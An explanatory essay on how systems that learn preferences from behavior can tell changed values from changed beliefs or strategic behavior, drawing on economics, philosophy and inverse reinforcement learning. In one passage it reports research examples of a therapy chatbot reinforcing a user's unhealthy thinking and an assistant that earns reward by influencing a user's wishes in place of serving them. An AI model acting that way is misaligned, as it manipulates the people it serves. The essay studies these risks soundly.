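# How to tell changed behavior from changed values in systems that learn from people

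## Why the same change in behavior can have three causes

A value learner is a system that infers what people care about from their behavior or feedback, then acts on the inference. Engineers build such systems because writing down in advance everything a person wants works badly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions everyday uses such as deciding which posts or photos to show a user, or which jobs a person would find rewarding. Once such a system is running, people begin to behave differently. They may have come to care about different things, changed their beliefs about what is on offer, or started trying to steer the system. A log of clicks or skips can look the same in all three cases, although the system should respond differently to each.

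The music streaming service Spotify, for example, lists searching, listening, skipping and saving among the actions that shape a listener's "taste profile", which it considers the most important input to its recommendations. In an interview published by Spotify, an employee said that playing a song through or skipping it sends "clear signals" of taste.

Chat assistants with a memory work from less structured material. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement about ChatGPT's memory, describes a background process that draws on many past conversations and picks up preferences without being explicitly asked to remember them. For example, a user who mentions living near San Francisco should later get local suggestions.

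The evidence can also be physical. Suppose a robot arm helps someone with weak hands to eat, and she pushes it away from her face. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that a robot should treat a push both as a correction to its current movement and as information about what the person wants from it in general. The recommender, the assistant and the arm are all adaptive systems, meaning that what they do later depends on what a person did earlier.

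### What the learner has to assume

For these systems, a person's values are what they care about for its own sake. Models represent values with a utility or reward function, which gives each outcome a number. Sensors can't measure that number directly, so a value learner has to infer it from behavior using an observation model, which is an assumption about how values produce behavior.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) compare inferring why people act from what they do to using sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to come back, but converting that time to a distance requires knowing how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. More pings can't supply that knowledge. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that psychology is needed in the same way, however much behavioral data is available. More data improves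 predictions of what people will do but leaves open why they do it.

The usual observation model treats behavior as a roughly rational choice. In the form that Jeon and colleagues give it, leaving out the step that translates a push or a spoken word into robot movements, the probability that a person with reward function *r* picks option *c* from a set *C* is

P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β·*r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β·*r*(*c*′)),

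where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost never misses. The learner then runs the formula backward with Bayes' rule, so that reward functions under which the observed choice was likely gain probability. When someone switches a robot off, for instance, the options are switching it off and doing nothing, and the learner concludes that she preferred a stopped robot to whatever it was about to do.

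In practice, the learner commonly makes three further assumptions. The first is that the person knows what her options are like. The second is that she reacts to the item in front of her and not to the system that chose it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) calls this exogeneity, meaning that someone who skips a video would have skipped it whichever algorithm had put it there. The third is that her values don't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) finds this assumption throughout current methods and describes it as unrealistic. A lasting shift in behavior often means that one of these assumptions has failed, but the formula doesn't identify which one.

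### A listener who stops finishing pop songs

Before a streaming service installs a recommender, a listener finishes 73% of the pop songs that come up. Some weeks after the installation, she finishes 38%. We can assume for now that the songs are as good as before and that she has nothing new to skip to.

She may have come to expect worse songs. A few seconds in, she has to decide whether to keep listening, and if she thinks the recommender picks filler, she will skip songs she would have enjoyed. She still likes good pop as much as before, but her beliefs about what the recommender picks have changed. A preference, in the sense of a ranking of particular options, depends on both values and beliefs, so it can change while values stay the same. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with chess. A player who only wants to win may often choose lines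 that capture the opponent's queen because she believes the capture leads to a win.

A listener may also skip a song she is enjoying because she thinks that finishing it will bring her twenty more like it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a Spotify user who ignores a "guilty pleasure" song for this reason. Behavior is strategic when a person chooses it partly for its effect on what the system learns and does later. The paper's formal model compares a naive user, who gives whatever response yields the most utility now, with a strategic user, who gives the responses that yield the most total utility over *T* rounds, given how she believes the system turns responses into recommendations. The two behave alike if there is only one round, but with more rounds they can behave quite differently while valuing the same things.

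Or she may like pop less than she used to. In that case, she would also skip the same songs on a friend's playlist, where no algorithm would learn from her choices.

With suitable parameters, each of these explanations can produce exactly the same fall, from 73% to 38%, but they call for different responses. If she underrates the songs, the recommender should try to correct that belief without changing its estimate of her taste, perhaps by letting her hear the chorus first or by telling her why it chose the song. If she is skipping songs to steer the recommender, it should keep some pop in the mix and give her an easier way to limit the supply than skipping music she likes. Spotify offers roughly this kind of control by letting a listener exclude a track or playlist from her taste profile, which reduces its influence on later recommendations. If she no longer likes pop as much, the recommender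 should offer less of it.

### What each misreading costs

The most likely mistake is to attribute every change in behavior to a change in values, because the usual observation model allows for little else. For example, a listener who likes pop may skip pop songs to keep the system from playing too many of them. A system that makes this mistake treats the skips as a loss of interest and stops playing pop altogether.

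Strategic behavior is also a problem for the operator because, as Cen and colleagues point out, behavior recorded under one algorithm may not predict behavior under another. A listener who skips songs only because the service is learning would let them play if the service stopped learning. Looking for a signal that users do not manipulate may only postpone the problem. In an example from Cen and colleagues, Facebook notices that people click "like" selectively and starts to track how fast they scroll. Users find out and scroll strategically, so Facebook looks for another signal.

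Mistaking a belief for a value produces odder results. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the pitfalls of this kind of inference, imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted a walk. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person guiding a robot toward treasure on a grid. She favors a move to the left because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. A learner that knows the true layout, and assumes she does too, will infer that she attaches a large reward to the left edge, which is worth nothing to her. In the listener's case, the mistake also tends to last, because the recommender stops offering pop and she never hears the songs that would have changed her mind.

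The opposite error is to explain away a real change of values. An operator who blames a false belief will try to persuade her with previews and second chances, though she already knows what the songs are like. An operator who blames strategy will discount her skips and keep playing pop, believing she secretly enjoys it. The second mistake is probably worse, because the operator can dismiss every further protest as strategic too. Carroll and colleagues describe a related failure in a system that keeps serving the values it first learned. In their example, the designers of a therapy chatbot model what a user named Charlie approves of at the start, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. They call the general problem "reward lock-in".

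Following a person's new values is risky when the system can influence those values. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then asks for fast food. If the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, it may earn more reward by soothing her worries about health than by helping with her diet, and she may end up content with the result. So even if the system correctly concludes that her values have changed, what it should do also depends on how they changed.

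Confusing a change in belief with a change in strategy does less damage, but still does some. Suppose a listener skips pop songs to keep a recommender from flooding her with them. If the recommender mistakes this for doubt about the quality of its pop selection, it may play more pop to win her over, which is what she was trying to prevent. If she skips the songs because she does doubt the selection, a recommender that mistakes this for an attempt to steer it will play less pop, even though she would gladly hear more if she trusted the selection.

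### Beliefs about the songs and beliefs about the system

Besides her beliefs about the songs, the listener has beliefs about whether the recommender learns from her, which actions it records, and how strongly it reacts. Cen and colleagues show how beliefs about a recommender affect behavior, using the example of a user who enjoys a cat video but does not want a feed full of cats. If she thinks the platform tracks viewing time, she stops the video early. If she thinks it tracks only likes and comments, she watches to the end but does not like or comment. Her utility from the video is the same in both cases, and her belief can change her behavior even if it is false.

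A changed belief about the system therefore usually appears as a changed strategy, and this is also true with assistants. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, temporary chats do not create or update memories. A user who learns this may ask her more embarrassing questions there, and the assistant's memory will then describe someone who never asks them.

The link is imperfect because news about the system can also change what people expect of the options. In Spotify's Discovery Mode, an artist or label marks songs as priorities, which makes Spotify more likely to recommend them, and Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams. Spotify says it recommends only songs that listeners will probably enjoy. A listener who hears about the program may doubt that and start skipping songs because she expects less of the music, without trying to train the system.

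The distinction is useful to designers. If the listener is skipping songs because they wrongly think that finishing one will bring twenty more, honestly explaining how the recommender works could end the skipping, but praising the songs would not.

### Habit, other options and unformed tastes

Some causes, such as habit, fit none of these descriptions well. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that much behavior is close to automatic. A listener may start skipping songs for a reason and continue after the reason has gone. Strategy in particular can become habitual in this way, and Cen and colleagues allow that planning ahead may already have done so for some users of recommendation platforms. A listener who once skipped pop strategically would then skip it even where no system was learning from her, and she would look very much like someone whose values had changed.

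The starting figure may also be a poor measure of what the listener values. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) note in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people reply to posts in anger and watch addictive videos out of temptation, so engagement with an item does not establish that they value it. The listener may have finished 73% of pop songs because her phone was in another room and she couldn't easily skip them.

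The options may also have changed, though the example has so far assumed they stayed the same. In the formula above, a choice is informative only relative to the set *C*, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that has to guess this set may get it wrong. If skipping a pop song used to lead to another middling track and now leads to excellent jazz, she will skip more often while liking pop exactly as much as before. Her circumstances can also change. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes a listener who wants calm music while working and a favorite, distracting singer while relaxing. A month with more work would change her average choices without changing what she wants in either setting.

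Finally, she may be finding out what she likes. Standard methods assume that a person already acts nearly as well as she can by her own standards. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that this assumption fails for someone who is still learning how to act. A recommender speeds up this learning by showing people unfamiliar things. Philosophers have discussed whether a newly discovered taste is a new value or a new belief about an old one.

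Because skips alone leave the cause open, researchers have looked for other evidence. Philosophers and economists have tried to define a change of values, and theorists have worked out how much behavior alone can reveal about its cause. In the laboratory, experimenters can assign people a goal, so that each participant's goal is known, or tell people different things about how a system learns and see whether they act differently. To test whether the recommender contributed to the fall to 38%, researchers can compare its users with a control group randomly assigned not to use it. They can then remove the recommender to see whether the fall lasts. They can also measure what the listener expects of the next song, or ask her what she likes and what she would play if nothing were learning from her. Spotify's *Taste Profile*, a feature still in beta, similarly lets listeners describe in their own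 words what to adjust. Researchers can also fit models that keep values, beliefs and constraints in separate terms, hoping the estimates will still hold when the system changes.

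## Philosophical and economic accounts of when values have changed

A chess player who captures queens only because she wants to win has what philosophers call a derived preference. A derived preference follows from a more basic preference together with a belief, while a fundamental preference doesn't follow from any other. One can find a fundamental preference, roughly, by repeatedly asking her why she prefers one thing to another until she answers that she just does. On this view, her values have changed only if a fundamental preference has changed.

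To tell whether someone's values have changed, we need to check whether their new preference follows from their old values plus the new information. Checking only whether new information came just before the change isn't enough. Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, imagine a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. He may well have learned something from the crash, but they find it unsatisfactory to attribute the change to that alone. The crash changed his priorities without giving him a reason to change them that was based on his old ones.

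Choices alone can't answer that. The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes the point against economists who define preferences by choices: a choice reveals a preference only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. Romeo drinks poison beside the sleeping Juliet, but like the person who walked to the closed café, he is mistaken about the facts. He wants to live with her and believes she is dead. (Theorists have also asked when a rich enough set of choices could settle both the belief and the preference.)

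### Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) tried to explain changes in behavior without any change in values. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes," by which they meant that one doesn't argue over tastes for the same reason that one doesn't argue over the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year. On this view, an economist who sees behavior change should look for a change in prices or incomes.

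Stigler and Becker use "price" very broadly. In their theory, people don't want market goods for their own sake, but combine them with time and skill to produce things they do want, such as the appreciation of music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain the same pattern with a utility function *U*(*M*, *Z*) that never changes, where *M* is music appreciation and *Z* is everything else. Appreciation depends on listening time and on skill, a form of "consumption capital" that grows with past listening. A practiced listener gets more appreciation from each hour, which lowers its price in their sense, so she consumes more of it for the same reason that people buy more of a good when its price falls.

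Suppose an hour of a music listener's time is worth $20 and, as a beginner, she gets one unit of appreciation from it. With practice she gets two units an hour, so the price of a unit falls from $20 to $10. (This leaves out a term in Stigler and Becker's formula for the future value of the skill she builds by listening now.) If she wanted two units at the old price and wants five at the new one, her listening rises from two hours to two and a half. If she wants only three, it falls to an hour and a half, although she gets more appreciation in total than before. Her tastes are the same in both cases, so her logged listening hours could rise or fall without any change in what she values.

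Stigler and Becker suppose that users produce "euphoria" from heroin, and that euphoria today reduces their capacity for euphoria later. The same euphoria then takes more heroin, so the user ends up with less euphoria. But if his demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that it falls little as euphoria becomes harder to produce, he takes more heroin to make up some of the loss. They conclude that someone who foresaw all this and used heroin anyway is better off than if others had stopped him. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that his tastes stayed fixed. If heroin changed what he cares about, we would first have to decide whether to judge his life by his old tastes or his new ones.

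They even treat advertising as a change in price, because an advertisement makes a household believe, correctly or not, that the same amount of the product gives it more of what it wants. Their "prices" therefore include beliefs as well as skills. The listener who went from finishing 73% of pop songs to finishing 38% fits this scheme easily. Perhaps the recommender played her a good deal of jazz, she became better at listening to it, and a minute spent on pop now takes a minute away from something she enjoys more.

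### Can every change be redescribed this way?

A change in a person's tastes can be formally redescribed as a change in her capital, with her tastes held fixed. If her utility from a collection of goods *x* differs between two years, *u*₁(*x*) in the first and *u*₂(*x*) in the second, we can define a commodity that she produces from *x* using a stock of capital *S*. Let *S* equal 1 in the first year and 2 in the second, and let the amount she produces be *u*ₛ(*x*). We can then say that she has always wanted as much of this commodity as possible, which predicts every choice she makes in both years. Nothing she does could count against this description, so it isn't an empirical claim.

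Stigler and Becker saw part of this. They wrote that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and called it "trivial" in that it only tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. They wanted readers to judge it by whether its explanations are more useful than those that appeal to changing tastes.

The theory makes predictions once someone adds restrictions. Stigler and Becker expect a tax to have a relatively small effect on addicts' use of harmfully addictive goods and a relatively large effect on goods like music, where exposure builds skill. Price data could contradict this, but this would be a test of their assumptions about capital and demand. An economist who thinks that heroin changes people's tastes could also expect addicts to respond weakly to price. The theory also relies on household production functions, which describe how people turn goods into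 what they want, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these are very difficult to determine.

It is still good advice to look for a change in what someone knows, what she can do and what she gives up when she chooses before concluding that her values have changed. But this doesn't show that values never change, and Stigler and Becker themselves said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

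### Accounts in which values can change

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three models, each of which allows more things to change than the one before. In the narrowest, only a person's information changes. For example, a listener learns that a label paid to promote a song and expects less of the song, but her view of what paid promotion implies and her wishes about music stay the same.

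A wider model also lets her prior beliefs change. It uses a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for experiences that shift a person's confidence without making her certain of anything. Suppose she thinks she would enjoy 80% of the songs from a careful recommender but only 30% from one that picks filler. After a dull week, her confidence that the recommender is careful drops from 70% to 30%. Her expected chance of enjoying the next song then falls from 65% to 45%, although her desires haven't changed. Bradley's widest model, which he calls generalized conditioning, lets her desires change too. She could be as sure as before that the next song is good pop but want it less.

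The widest model includes the others as special cases, so the argument for fixed tastes has to rest on simplicity. Bradley doubts that assuming fixed tastes is simpler. Keeping tastes constant may require assuming changes in belief that are as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, describe a way preferences could change without any learning. In their example, a person chooses among cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. She ranks cakes with both properties highest, then those that are only healthy, then those that are only sweet, then those that are neither. When both properties matter to her, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet, unhealthy one. On a day when only sweetness motivates her, she prefers the sweet one. Only the set of properties that motivate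 her has changed. Her knowledge of the cakes is the same, and so is her underlying ranking of properties, which Dietrich and List call the weighing relation.

Dietrich and List argue that preference change can't, in general, be treated as learning. A person who learns by Bayes' rule must already have given some probability to whatever she later finds out, so a consideration that had never occurred to her couldn't change her preferences. She would also have no need to guard against her own future preferences, yet a man fighting alcoholism may stay out of a bar because he expects that he would prefer to drink once inside. And because learning rules possibilities out, it has trouble explaining why someone keeps switching between two preferences as her surroundings change. A theorist could save the learning account by adding ever finer options for the person to have beliefs about, but Dietrich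 and List find that psychologically implausible.

Their own theory has the same weakness as Stigler and Becker's unless it limits which properties can motivate a person and when. They accept this and show that even a modest limit makes the theory testable. For example, if at most three properties can matter to someone at once, she can sort her options into no more than eight ranks, and a ninth would refute the hypothesis.

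It is less clear whether the cake eater's values have changed. Her weighing relation is fixed, and the model doesn't explain how someone who ranked health above sweetness might come to reverse that ranking. Dietrich and List offer a second reading, in which her preferences over the options as she perceives them are stable and only her perception varies. They think we may need psychology to decide between the two readings.

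### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and leaves, saying that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the story to ask why satisfying people's wants should guide social choice if those wants adjust to what people can get. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from grapes he no longer wants. Elster attributes the fox's change to a "drive", a process that works without the fox's knowledge, unlike a Buddhist's deliberate effort to want less.

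But the fox talks about the grapes, and perhaps only his beliefs about them have changed. In the epigraph to Elster's chapter, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm says that calling the grapes unripe would be good Buddhism if it didn't depend on an illusion about them. *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes* (2007), by the philosopher Brian Hill, compares three models of the phenomenon.

The fox's departure fits at least three explanations. He may like sweet grapes as much as ever but now believe that these are sour, in which case one ripe grape should bring him back. He may know that they are sweet but no longer care for sweet grapes, in which case a ripe one would not tempt him. Or he may see the choice differently. At first he was choosing between grapes and no grapes, and now he is choosing between another embarrassing jump and leaving with dignity. In that case he would eat a bunch that fell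 at his feet without needing to be told that it was ripe.

So an observer has to see what the fox does in more than one situation, and Hill focuses mainly on the difficulties this raises. To explain two decisions together, the observer must assume that something about the fox stayed the same between them. The test itself can make that assumption false. A fox who had truly lost his taste for grapes might recover it when handed one, and the observer would then wrongly conclude that he had only been mistaken about the fruit.

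### Finding out what one likes

A person who first tries oysters at forty and loves them has either changed her values or learned something about herself. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model such cases as learning. In their model, each good has a fixed value to the consumer, which she doesn't know and estimates from how much she enjoys the bundles of goods she consumes. Her enjoyment of a bundle is a known baseline plus the values of the goods in it plus noise. They point out that the fixed values can represent either her tastes or the qualities of the goods. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so in this model discovering a taste is like discovering a fact about the world.

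The bundles strongly affect what she learns. Suppose a singer is worth 2 to her and the backing band 6, but she believes the singer is worth 5 and the band 3. As long as a service always plays them together, she expects 8 and, apart from noise, gets 8, so she has no reason to correct either estimate. If the service then plays the singer alone, she gets 2 where she expected 5 and starts skipping. To an observer, she seems to be losing her taste for the singer, but her taste hasn't changed. Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider who knew her errors could choose bundles that keep her from correcting them. They also find that this kind of learning can produce the shifting, inconsistent judgments that psychologists often take as evidence that people construct preferences as they go.

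Other researchers, including Kanwal and Tran (2026), argue that people form preferences through interaction and don't simply uncover them. Their paper, *Constructive Alignment*, is about how AI systems influence what people want. It cites research in which making a choice changed people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. For example, someone with only a vague attitude to jazz may have had no earlier taste to discover.

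In principle, researchers can tell whether someone discovered a taste or acquired it. If the listener liked jazz all along, she should have enjoyed it about as much on first hearing as she does now. If she built up the skill to appreciate it, as Stigler and Becker suppose, her enjoyment should have grown with practice. Her choices could look much the same either way, because even someone who enjoys jazz at once may need several hearings before she trusts her impression. Researchers would therefore have to measure her enjoyment separately from her choices.

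### A working criterion

For practical purposes, a change counts as a change in values if it would remain once the person had her earlier beliefs and incentives back. Suppose the listener regains her old opinion of the recommender's picks, has the same alternatives to skip to as before, and knows that nothing is learning from her. If she goes back to finishing 73% of pop songs, her values haven't changed. If she finishes 60%, changes in her beliefs and incentives account for 22 points of the 35-point fall. The remaining 13 may reflect a change in values, though an ingrained habit of skipping would also remain.

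The businessman who took up charity after the crash passes the test for changed values, as long as he would keep giving with his old beliefs about the world. A discovered taste doesn't pass, because a listener would make her old choices again if she got her old mistaken estimates back. Skill is a harder case, because Stigler and Becker would count the listener's new ear for jazz as a change in price and restore that as well, and then hardly any change would count as a change of values. It is better to define incentives narrowly, as what her actions bring her, and to leave her capacity for enjoyment as it is.

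A deeper weakness of the criterion is that people can disagree about which beliefs to restore. Dietrich and List mention a man with racist preferences who gives them up after bonding with a new neighbor of a different racial background. Suppose he used to believe that people of that background were dishonest. If restoring that belief would make him avoid them again, the criterion attributes the change to belief. But he may also have come to think that their interests matter as much as his own. Some philosophers regard that as a belief, which he could get right or wrong, and would restore his old view too. Others regard it as the new value itself and would leave it in place. The same problem arises if the listener has come to think that pop is shallow. Whether people say that her beliefs or her values changed will depend on whether they take "shallow" to state a fact about the songs or to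 express distaste.

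## Mathematical results on what behavior alone can show

Writing the listener's choice as an equation makes it easier to see why her skips fit several explanations. Let *v* be how much she values good pop, *q* the quality she expects of the next pop song, and *s* what finishing it is worth to her because of its effect on later recommendations. Suppose that

log-odds of playing a song to the end = *v*·*q* + *s*.

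The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of her chance of finishing to her chance of skipping. This is the usual observation model for a choice between two options, with units chosen so that its reliability parameter is 1.

In this invented example, *v* = 1, *q* = 1 and *s* = 0 before the service installs the recommender. Her log-odds are 1.0, so she finishes 73% of pop songs. Afterwards they are −0.5, and she finishes 38%. If her values alone changed, *v* fell to −0.5, and good pop now puts her off. If her beliefs about the songs alone changed, *q* fell to −0.5, and she now expects a pop song to be worse than whatever she would hear after skipping it. If she is only trying to steer the recommender, *s* fell to −1.5. A combination of changes, such as *v* = 0.5, *q* = 0.5 and *s* = −0.75, gives the same log-odds.

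However long its log, the service has only one number, her log-odds, from which to work out three.

It could find out more with two tests. The first is to switch learning off and convince her that it has, which would make *s* zero. The second is to show her how good the songs really are, which would bring *q* back to 1 if they are as good as before.

| What changed | Share finished now | With learning off | With true quality known |
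|---|---|---|---|
| Values (*v* = −0.5) | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Beliefs about the songs (*q* = −0.5) | 38% | 38% | 73% |
| Strategy (*s* = −1.5) | 38% | 73% | 38% |
| Some of each (*v* = 0.5, *q* = 0.5, *s* = −0.75) | 38% | 56% | 44% |

The tests can also separate the three terms when all of them are present. Switching learning off raises the log-odds from −0.5 to 0.25, so *s* must have been −0.75. When the listener knows the true quality, the log-odds are *v* + *s* = −0.25, so *v* is 0.5 and *q* is −0.25. This works only if each test changes one term. A listener who hears that the service has stopped learning about her may also expect worse songs from it, which would change *q* as well as *s*.

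### More unknowns than equations

The equation covers one kind of choice, but a recommender responds to a history of choices. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process. At each step, a person in state *s* takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts compared with this one. (The letters *s* and β have new meanings here.) For the listener, the state might be the current song together with the recommender's estimate of her taste, and her actions are finishing and skipping.

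Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists work backward from behavior to such a model. Computer scientists call the task inverse reinforcement learning. Her values are in *r*, and her beliefs about what follows from each action are in *p*. She judges an action by

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β·E[*V*(*s*′)],

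where *V*(*s*′) is the total she expects from the next state onward. The second term is where strategy comes in, because it makes her care about what the system will do next. The log-odds between two actions are the difference between their *Q* values (again with suitable units), and behavior gives the observer nothing but these differences.

Rawat and Rust count 1 + |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) + |*S*|²|*A*| unknowns in the model, where |*S*| is the number of states and |*A*| the number of actions, while behavior supplies |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) numbers. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 321 unknowns (the discount factor, 20 rewards and 300 transition probabilities), and behavior supplies 20 numbers. The probabilities that follow each action must sum to one, so 30 of the 300 aren't free, but that still leaves 291 unknowns. There are far more unknowns than equations, and many combinations of values and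 beliefs fit the same behavior perfectly.

Economists often close most of the gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what follows from their actions match the actual probabilities. An analyst can then estimate *p* from data, and usually picks a value for β rather than estimating it. This assumption is hard to defend for a listener who has recently started using a new recommender, because it implies that she already knows how the recommender will respond to each skip and so rules out false beliefs about the system.

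Even when an observer knows everything except the rewards, behavior doesn't determine them, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The example has 10 states with three actions each, so there are 30 rewards. (Rawat and Rust count 20 because they set the reward for one action in each state to zero.) Behavior still supplies only 20 numbers, which leaves 10 free, one for each state. For any values *V* the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the behavior.

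### Two listeners who behave alike

Suppose two listeners, Ana and Bea, use a service whose feed is either mixed or flooded with pop. If a listener finishes a pop song, the feed is flooded at the next step, and if she skips it, the feed is mixed. Ana gains 1 from finishing a pop song but loses 2 at every step when the feed is flooded. Bea doesn't mind a flooded feed, but she no longer likes pop and loses 0.5 from finishing a pop song. β is 0.75 for both.

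Ana gains 1 by finishing a song but expects to lose 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 at the next step as a result, so her log-odds of finishing it are 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Bea's log-odds are also −0.5. Each therefore finishes 38% of pop songs in either feed, however long we observe them.

They are an instance of a general rule. If *r* explains someone's behavior, then so does

*r*(*s*, *a*) + β·E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*)

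for any function *h* that gives each state a number. Andrew Ng and colleagues described this transformation in 1999 and called it potential-based reward shaping. To turn Ana's rewards into Bea's, let *h* be −2 for a flooded feed and 0 for a mixed one.

| Feed | Action | Ana's reward | Added term | Bea's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Finish | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Mixed | Skip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
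| Flooded | Finish | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Flooded | Skip | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The added terms cancel over time. At each step the person gains β·*h* for the state she is about to enter, and one step later she loses *h* for being in it, which is the same amount after discounting. Only −*h* for her starting state remains. She can't change that state, so the value of every plan shifts by the same amount and her ranking of plans stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a matching result for continuous states and actions, so the ambiguity doesn't come from modeling the world as a few discrete states.

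The cancellation depends on the environment, because the expected value of *h*(*s*′) uses the old transition probabilities. Suppose the service stops learning, so that neither finishing nor skipping affects the next feed. Ana no longer has a reason to skip songs she likes, so her log-odds rise to 1.0 and she finishes 73%, while Bea's stay at −0.5 and she finishes 38%. Cao and colleagues connect the problem with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a change of policy will systematically change people's decision rules. To predict what people will do under the new policy, an analyst may need the specific rewards they face, not just some rewards that fit the observed behavior.

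Some experiments don't distinguish Ana from Bea. Suppose the service keeps learning but pays its listeners a bonus worth 1 for each pop song they finish. Both women's log-odds of finishing a pop song rise to 0.5, so both finish 62%. The service can predict this result without knowing which woman it is dealing with. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions of this kind are safe even when the rewards themselves are uncertain.

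Common shortcuts lead analysts to infer Bea's rewards without noticing that they have ruled out Ana's. One is to take the logarithm of each choice probability as the reward, which Rawat and Rust show always fits the behavior perfectly. From Ana's record this gives about −0.97 for finishing and −0.47 for skipping, which are Bea's rewards shifted by a constant. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly make the same assumption, that people ignore the future. Another shortcut fixes the reward of one action in each state, say by setting skipping to zero. Skipping in a flooded feed is worth −2 to Ana, so once the analyst sets it to zero, only Bea's rewards fit. Rawat and Rust call such an assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong one still fits the observed behavior perfectly and the error shows up only when the environment changes.

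### Separating values from the way a person chooses

Ana and Bea both choose sensibly, apart from some noise. But people also act out of habit, forget things and give in to temptation, so an observer has to infer how they choose as well as what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could work out both the reward function and the planner.

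Behavior alone can't reveal a reward function if the planner is unknown, because for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behavior. A listener who skips pop may therefore love it, hate it or care only about something unrelated to music. Observing more environments separated Ana from Bea, but it need not help here, because a suitable planner can match whatever the listener does in each one.

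Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out contrived planners. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing in question. Any pair that reproduces her behavior contains a description of that behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to this limit. For example, she might want nothing and just happen to act this way, or she might want, at every moment, to do exactly what she then does. Once a program describes her behavior, either explanation adds only a line or two.

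A believable account has to specify much more, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it seems to sway them more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that believable accounts are longer than absurd ones. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to an account's length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who dislikes pop and chooses well from someone who loves pop and chooses as badly as possible.

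People have suggested several ways to keep using simplicity to choose between pairs of planner and reward function. One is to count a program's running time as well as its length, but the absurd pairs can be made to run quickly too. Another is to limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, which fails because each absurd pair already has one trivial half. A third is to require the two halves to be about equally complex. This would exclude the standard examples, but one could build other absurd pairs that meet the requirement.

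The more constructive reply is to accept the result and add assumptions. People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few weak ones will be enough. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues cite the result as still valid and assume a model of how people choose. The softmax formula behind the listener's equation is one such assumption.

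If we assume that people usually choose what they want, we exclude the listener who loves pop and always chooses badly, but not the one who wants exactly what she does at every moment. To exclude her, we also need an assumption about values, for example that they don't change from one moment to the next without a reason. This is sensible in ordinary life, but it is awkward when studying whether a recommender has changed people's values, because it already assumes something about how values change.

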